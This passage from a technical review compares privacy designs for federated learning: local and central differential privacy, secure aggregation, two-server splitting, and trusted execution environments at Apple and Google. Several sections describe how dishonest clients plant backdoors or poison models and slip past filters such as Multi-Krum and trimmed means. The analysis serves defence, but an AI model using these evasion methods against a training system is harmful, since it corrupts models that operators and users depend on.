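Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central privacy both defend better than clipping alone, but in this test that holds only for the looser clip bound. Clipping with a bound of 3 did almost as well as central privacy and barely reduced accuracy, so most of the benefit may come from limiting each client's influence. Local privacy helped only when the dishonest clients added noise like everyone else. When they skipped it, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, because noisy training reduced the honest clients' influence.

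Later tests gave a darker picture. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied clients that try to ruin the model altogether. With 2 of 20 clients dishonest, they measured these error rates, where guessing gives 90%:

| Task and local method | No attack | Random false reports | Strongest attack that keeps the noise | Strongest attack that skips it |
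|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy gradients, ε = 13 | 5.2% | 30.9% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| MNIST, two-valued reports, ε = 0.75 | 11.3% | 56.3% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy gradients, ε = 85 | 36.8% | 54.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Making dishonest clients add noise gives no protection when they can choose the data or model they add it to. The epsilon of 0.75 applies to each parameter separately, so the epsilon of a whole report is far larger. The server in these tests did not clip or filter the reports.

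### Why local noise makes false reports harder to stop

Servers often defend against attacks by discarding reports that differ from the rest. Multi-Krum keeps the reports closest to their neighbours, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Local noise undermines both defences because it makes the honest reports differ more from one another.

With PrivUnit2 on the MNIST network at ε₁ = 500, two honest reports of updates of length 1 lie about 82 apart, even though the updates themselves differ by at most 2. A false report near zero lies only 58 from each of them, so Multi-Krum would select it ahead of the honest ones. The server can't reject the false report for being short, because an honest phone with a tiny update could send the same report.

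Wang and colleagues tested attacks designed to get past these filters. When clients added noise to their gradients, 15% dishonest clients pushed the error under Multi-Krum above 60%, and 20% pushed it close to 80%. Against the trimmed mean, 15% were enough to raise the error to as much as 90% on MNIST. With stronger local noise, at ε = 0.75, highly effective attacks needed only 5 to 10% of clients. These results assume that the attackers can read every honest report before sending their own, which encrypting the connection should prevent. With 20 clients, 15% is also only three participants, whereas an attacker would need to control hundreds of phones to reach the same share of a large cohort.

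Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, found the same conflict in a small simulation with artificial data, where 5 of 20 clients reversed their updates. A trimmed mean reached 76.7% accuracy without noise and 65.1% with it. The combination therefore did worse than always choosing the more common of the two classes, which would have scored about 70%. Noise alone gave no protection from the attack.

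Long reports also give dishonest phones more influence. The server has to accept vectors of length 58, although an honest phone's signal has length 1. A dishonest phone can put the whole length into one direction and so count as much as 58 honest phones that agree. In a cohort of 20,000, about 340 dishonest phones, or 1.7%, could cancel the signal from all the others. At ε₁ = 50, 66 phones would be enough. Without the local layer, and with a clip bound of 1, it would take half the cohort. Gaussian reports with a local epsilon of 500 have a length of about 139, so letting clients supply the central noise further increases each dishonest client's possible influence.

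Training fewer parameters reduces this influence as well as the noise. Training a hundredth as many would reduce the factor from 58 to about 6. A clip bound below 58 wouldn't help, because it would shorten both honest and dishonest reports.

Restricting the form of reports may also help. Wang and colleagues found that Multi-Krum worked best with two-valued reports, where a client can send only one of two permitted numbers for each parameter. Attackers then needed 20 to 25% of clients to do serious damage on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, but only 5 to 10% on CIFAR-10.

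A server that can read PrivUnit2 reports can also check for groups of phones pushing strongly in the same direction. Such a group would stand out because honest reports are almost exactly at right angles to one another. The attackers could hide by adding random components to their reports, but that would reduce their influence. This check and Multi-Krum both compare individual reports, so neither works in its ordinary form when the server can see only the sum.

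## Encryption and sealed hardware in place of local noise

Encryption and sealed hardware can hide individual reports from insiders, who then can't test a candidate against a report or reconstruct anything from it. Clients therefore need to add much less noise themselves, or none, and accuracy comes close to that of ordinary central differential privacy. In exchange, people have to trust that other clients, a second server or a chip maker will not help the operator see individual reports.

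### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each report behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. Suppose three phones hold the values 5, 2 and 4 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so that counting starts again at 0 after 99. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number: 71 for A and B, 38 for A and C, and 90 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the number to its value, and the other subtracts it from its own.

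| Phone | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 71 + 38 | 14 |
| B | 2 | − 71 + 90 | 21 |
| C | 4 | − 38 − 90 | 76 |

The messages add up to 111, which is 11 modulo 100, the correct total. Each mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so a masked message reveals nothing about the value underneath. The paired noise of Yang and colleagues also cancels in the sum, but it is bell-shaped, so each message always reveals a little about its value.

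The arithmetic works only on whole numbers, so clients must round their updates and draw any noise from a whole-number distribution. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes a protocol that lets clients round to different levels of precision.

Masks alone leave the exact sum visible, so each client also adds a small share of the central noise before masking. An insider then sees only the noised sum. In the earlier example with 10,000 clients and local noise of 0.05, this lowers the insider's epsilon for one round from several hundred to 1.3. The result is as accurate as if a trusted server had added the same total noise.

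### Dropouts and collusion

If phone C disconnects after agreeing on its masks, the messages from A and B add up to 35 instead of 7, because their masks with C no longer cancel. The server needs the other phones' help to remove those masks. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which each client splits its mask secrets into shares and gives them to other clients before the round begins. In Shamir's secret sharing, any T + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret, but T shares reveal nothing about it.

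If C's message is only late, a server that has already recovered C's masks could read it when it arrives. Each client therefore adds a second mask that no partner knows, and splits that into shares too. If a client has reported, the others help the server remove only its second mask. If it has dropped out, they help remove only its paired masks, so the second mask still hides its message if it arrives late.

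Raising the threshold T + 1 protects against collusion with more clients but tolerates fewer dropouts. With 100 clients and a threshold of 67, a server that otherwise follows the protocol learns nothing extra by colluding with up to 66 clients, and the round can still finish if up to 33 clients drop out.

In the original protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask, so the work grows with the square of the cohort size. Newer protocols give most of the work to a small committee. *DisAgg* (2026) tested one with 10,000 clients and found it at least three times as fast as OPA, a competing protocol. The committee had to be larger, and the round took longer, when a larger share of clients was expected to drop out or collude. The test model had only 10,000 parameters, whereas Gboard's models have millions.

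Fake phones under the operator's control can also leave out their share of the noise. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) consider this a basic weakness of distributed noise, because clients cannot easily tell whether the others in their cohort are genuine.

### Two servers and a hidden cohort

Talwar and colleagues avoid the exchanges between phones by splitting each report between two servers, which they call the leader and the helper. A phone with the value m picks a random number r. It sends r to one server and m − r to the other, again using modular arithmetic. Either number alone is completely random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the reports. A phone sends its report once and can then disconnect.

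The method comes from an earlier system called Prio, which also lets a phone attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden report satisfies a rule, such as a maximum length, without revealing anything else about the report. This restores some of the protection against false reports that a server loses when it can't inspect them. But the rule has to allow for the noise that honest phones add. On the MNIST network, noise of 0.05 in each parameter gives a report a length of about 90, so a dishonest phone could still send an update in one direction that is up to 90 times as long as an honest phone's update of length 1.

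The design also hides who takes part. Each phone decides at random whether to join a round, then sends its report through relays that conceal its network address. A single-use token proves that the report comes from a genuine device. One organisation checks the device and another issues the token, so neither can connect the device to the report. Phones can collect tokens in advance at random times, so nobody can use timing to match a token request to a report.

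Talwar and colleagues describe the benefit as reducing epsilon from about 100 to about 1. But in their example of 2,500 rounds, part of that reduction comes from counting only the rounds a client joins. Anonymity itself reduces epsilon by a factor of about ten, from 8.3 to 0.8.

The saving increases as the sampling rate q falls. Epsilon shrinks roughly in proportion to √q, so for the same total privacy loss, an operator can train about 1/q times as many models. Talwar and colleagues estimate that 1/q ranges from 20 to 10,000 in practice and is typically in the hundreds.

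The guarantee assumes that an attacker controls at most one server and no more than half of the minimum cohort. If the attacker controls half the reports, epsilon rises by a factor of about √2. To make such an attack harder, the servers can reject batches that arrive at more than twice the expected rate. Phones also check that their instructions appear in a public log, which prevents the operator from sending one person a special task. A task aimed at a very narrow group could still single someone out, so Talwar and colleagues suggest allowing only targeting criteria that many people meet.

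Two departments of one company could run the two servers. An insider would then need help from the other department to read the reports, but the company as a whole could still read them. Having an independent organisation run one of the servers gives stronger protection. An attacker who controls both servers gets the reports without names, each with only its small share of noise.

Because the phones supply the noise, this design can't use the correlated noise of DP-FTRL, so it depends on random sampling and must keep the cohort secret. For Gboard, Google instead chose DP-FTRL, with the server adding the noise, which avoids the need for random sampling.

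### Secret sharing on top of full local noise

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) keeps the full local noise and adds secret sharing. In DDP-SA, its method, each client limits the size of each record's gradient, adds Laplace noise to their sum and splits the result into shares for several intermediate servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and a main server combines the totals.

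An attacker must control every intermediate server or intercept every link that carries a report's shares to read that report, which would still contain the local noise. The round can't finish if one server's total is missing, and the method doesn't handle client dropouts.

DDP-SA's stated epsilon is the same as for local noise alone, because the proof treats secret sharing as post-processing and does not count other clients' noise. The method therefore loses as much accuracy as local privacy does. Its epsilon of 0.1 also covers only one record in one round. Over the 2,436 rounds of training, the paper's composition formula gives a total epsilon of about 47 at δ = 10⁻⁴.

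Wei and colleagues report that their model explained 96.7% of the variation in the test data, compared with 93.6% with local noise alone. However, the task was to learn y = x₁ + x₂ + 1, which takes three parameters, and the experiments used only a handful of clients. Secret sharing is unlikely to explain the gain, since the main server recovers the same noisy sum with or without it. When no noise was added, the model scored 99.99% both with and without sharing. Chance or a difference in implementation more likely caused the gain.

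Training took 203 minutes with DDP-SA and 172 with local noise alone. Clipping the gradients took 92% of each client's time, and creating and sending the shares took about 8%. With three intermediate servers, a client uploads three times as much data.

### Apple's systems since 2018

Apple put a version of the two-layer design into use. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, describe the system, and their team included Bhowmick, Freudiger and Kapoor from the 2018 paper. A model update passes through these steps:

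1. The phone adds what the paper calls "a relaxed version of local DP noise".
2. It encrypts the report with a public key for that training round and sends it to Apple.
3. The server removes IP addresses and other identifiers, then stores the encrypted report in a central database.
4. An aggregation service receives the reports in random order. It holds the private key only temporarily and decrypts and combines the reports in memory.
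5. The server adds central noise to the updated model before passing it to the script that runs the training.

Paulik and colleagues give no local or central epsilon, clip bound or noise level. They confirm that Apple combined the two layers, but not that it used settings like those in the 2018 experiments. They mention a predictive keyboard and spoken trigger phrase detection as applications of federated learning at Apple.

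Removing identifiers makes it harder for an insider to link several reports from the same phone, in which case their epsilons would add up. It doesn't prevent the candidate test, which works without identifiers. If someone could make the aggregation service reveal its decrypted reports, only the local noise would protect them. Paulik and colleagues note that secure aggregation would reduce this exposure, but that its overhead at the time effectively limited cohorts to hundreds of devices.

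Apple later collected statistics by splitting each phone's data between two servers. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains how Apple learns what people photograph at popular places, which helps the Photos app choose cover pictures for collections. The team first tried local differential privacy alone, but the noise hid all but the most prominent patterns. In the newer method, each phone picks one place and category at random, such as Central Park and "person". It marks that pair with a 1 in a long list of zeros, flips entries at random and splits the list between the two servers, called the leader and the helper.

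The servers release totals only for cohorts above a minimum size, which Apple set at 150,000 devices. Each server also adds its own noise, so the privacy guarantee holds even if one of them reveals its share. When both are honest, the added noise has twice the variance needed. Apple has used the system to measure how often people photograph 4.5 million combinations of place and category. The system combines local noise, secret sharing and server noise, which is practical because counts tolerate local noise much better than large model updates do.

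Apple's more recent published results on model training concern the central layer. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that chooses which app should handle a request to a virtual assistant. In simulations with a central epsilon of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the model reached 85.2% accuracy with 10,000 devices per round and 83% with 1,000. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 85.6%.

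Ji and colleagues also adapted an existing model to new data and found that training only its top layer worked better than training the whole model. This supports the earlier advice to train fewer parameters. Apple has not settled the question of trust, since its 2026 privacy workshop still covered trust models, attacks and privacy accounting (Apple, 2026).

### Google's sealed servers

Google's earlier federated learning system could use secure aggregation with distributed noise. The system that Daly and colleagues presented in September 2026 replaces both with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which keep a program's memory encrypted and can prove to others which program is running. Phones no longer compute updates. They upload their training data in encrypted form, and the training happens inside the TEEs:

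1. A key management service, which also runs in TEEs, creates the encryption keys.
2. The phone checks a public log for the service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the exact training program that may use the data.
3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads it once.
4. When training starts, the key service gives the decryption keys only to TEEs that prove they are running the approved software.
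5. The program selects data for each round, computes the updates, clips them and adds noise. The operator receives only the noised models.

Anyone can read the published program and check whether it adds the promised noise, which was impossible in the earlier system.

The key service also records which results the program has released. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206, it can restart from round 200 or later but not earlier, because restarting earlier would release the same round's model twice with fresh noise. The keys expire after a set time, although *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that outsiders can't verify this deadline in the related analytics system.

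### What Google gained

The Gboard comparison shows how much training improves when the server can schedule data it has already collected. It doesn't measure how much local noise degrades training, because both systems use central differential privacy.

| Measure | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Most rounds any device joined, English model | 8 of 5,000 | 3 of 5,000 |
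| Smallest gap between a device's rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| zCDP of the English models in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the earlier system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point during the Japanese training, but 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million never finished one. The TEE system collected its 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Both runs had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices, so the average device contributed about 2.3 times in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one. Training needs less noise for the same guarantee when each device contributes fewer times and its contributions are further apart.

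The live test gave each model to 3.5 million devices. The more private model had no measurable effect on typing speed or on how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. Its zCDP was a third of the production model's, but epsilon fell by less than half, from about 7.9 to 4.4 by the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻⁹.

So far, Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines. To benefit from sampling as well, the system would have to hide from the operator which uploads enter each round. Daly and colleagues suggest verifiably shuffling the uploads, or having the program request more uploads than it uses.

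### What can leak from a TEE

Google's system relies on the chip maker and the operator not colluding, and on the chip isolating the program. That isolation is incomplete. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, studied what a hypothetical insider at Google could learn by watching the machines from outside. The system they studied counts and sums data rather than training models, but they expect any sufficiently similar system to have the same problem.

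Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. If a table of partial counts lists only the categories that have appeared so far, it gets longer when someone adds a new one. An insider who supplied all the other data could use that change to learn about one person's contribution. Memory use can reveal the same thing, because a program reserves more memory as its tables grow.

Bell-Clark and colleagues use differential privacy to hide these signals. They pad messages to a random length, which Google has implemented, and propose enlarging tables at slightly random times. Each defence has its own ε and δ, which add to those of the published results. They leave four other signals for future research: the timing of messages, the program's pattern of data reads, its pattern of code reads, and changes in its encrypted memory. Observing some of these requires deep access to the host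 machine, which an operator's staff may have.

A dishonest operator might also try to reset a TEE to an earlier state. Takagi and Hasegawa explain why this is especially dangerous with correlated noise. In the earlier two-round example, the noise was z₁ in the first round and z₂ − z₁/2 in the second. If the operator could repeat the second round many times with fake clients, each time with a new z₂, they could average the results to find z₁. Subtracting z₁ from the first round's output would reveal that round's exact sum.

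Google's key service stores the record of past releases together with the decryption keys, so the operator can't erase the record by restarting the whole service without also destroying the keys. According to Takagi and Hasegawa, the weakness of such designs is that the stored state can become unrecoverable if most of the machines crash. Their alternative uses a single TEE and has randomly chosen phones check its record in each round. They estimate that the operator's chance of passing off a false record can be as low as one in 100 million.

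Trusted execution environments (TEEs) handle fake clients better than distributed noise does. The program inside the TEE adds all the noise, so fake uploads can distort the model but can't weaken the privacy of genuine clients.

### What each design asks people to trust

| Design | What must hold | What an insider gets if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| PrivUnit2 on the device | The phone runs the correct randomiser | The exact update |
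| Secure aggregation with distributed noise | Enough clients are genuine and don't collude | Reports with a small share of noise |
| Two servers with a hidden cohort | One server is honest, enough clients are genuine and the relays hide their identities | Reports with a small share of noise |
| TEEs that train on uploaded data | The chip isolates the program, its maker doesn't collude and the published program is sound | The training data itself |

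Local noise is the only one of these protections that needs no trust in anyone's server. It still depends on the phone's software, which the operator often writes. The other designs also depend on that software, because it must mask, split or encrypt the data correctly. The phone's software is easier to check than a server because researchers can reverse-engineer it, and Apple gave this as a reason for starting with local privacy in Photos.

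PrivUnit2's long reports greatly increase the central noise for a large model, which lowers accuracy. Secure aggregation and TEEs avoid that increase, so for a large model with an ordinary cohort they provide much stronger protection from insiders than PrivUnit2 does at the same accuracy, as long as their assumptions hold.

### Whether to keep a weak local layer

Talwar and colleagues note that local randomisers can provide "a backup level of formal privacy" if the servers fail. With distributed noise, this backup requires no extra noise, because clients must add their shares anyway. But it weakens as the cohort grows, since each client adds less noise. The table assumes total noise of 5, updates of length at most 1 and an insider with a uniform prior. The last column shows the minimum number of features the insider must be trying to recover, at an accuracy of 0.7, for the zCDP bound of Balle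 and colleagues to give any protection.

| Clients that share the noise | Noise per client | Local zCDP | Features needed for any protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 80 | About 240 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 800 | About 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 8,000 | About 24,000 |

Adding PrivUnit2 only as a backup is harder to justify for a large model. The operator would lose accuracy in every round to prepare for a failure that may never happen. The backup would also be weakest against the attackers it is most likely to face. The 2018 design was meant to protect against curious employees who come across a stranger's report, and encryption already stops them. Someone who persuades a second organisation to collude, or attacks a chip, more likely has a particular person in mind and may know enough to test a guess about that person's data. A local epsilon of 500 provides little protection against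 such a test.

The main exception is bulk theft, in which a hacker breaks into both servers and copies millions of reports. The hacker knows little about most of the people behind those reports, so protection against reconstruction could still matter. Deleting reports as soon as the servers have added them up also limits the damage without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't help against a hacker who already has access when the reports arrive.

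Google's system can't easily add this kind of backup because its phones upload data once, before training begins, and so have no updates to randomise. In Meta's Papaya system and the design by Takagi and Hasegawa, phones compute updates and TEEs combine them. If the hardware fails, the insider gets updates rather than the original text. But these designs give up the scheduling and wider participation that improved Gboard's results.

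Even light noise on those updates would hurt accuracy with DP-FTRL. If 6,500 phones each added noise of 0.03 times the clip bound, the sum would gain noise of 2.4 times the clip bound, less than half of the 5.16 used in Google's English example. But the phones' noise wouldn't cancel between rounds, so after 5,000 rounds it would have built up to about 171 times the clip bound, probably far more than the correlated noise. The reconstruction bound would still protect only data with more than about 6,600 unpredictable features.

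Local noise is easiest to justify for simple counts, where a local epsilon below 10 still gives useful results. If both of Apple's servers failed to protect the data, an insider would find lists with many randomly flipped entries, and shuffling could still provide a reasonable central guarantee. For large models, an operator gets more protection from an independent second server, or from TEEs that outsiders can audit, than from adding PrivUnit2 to either.
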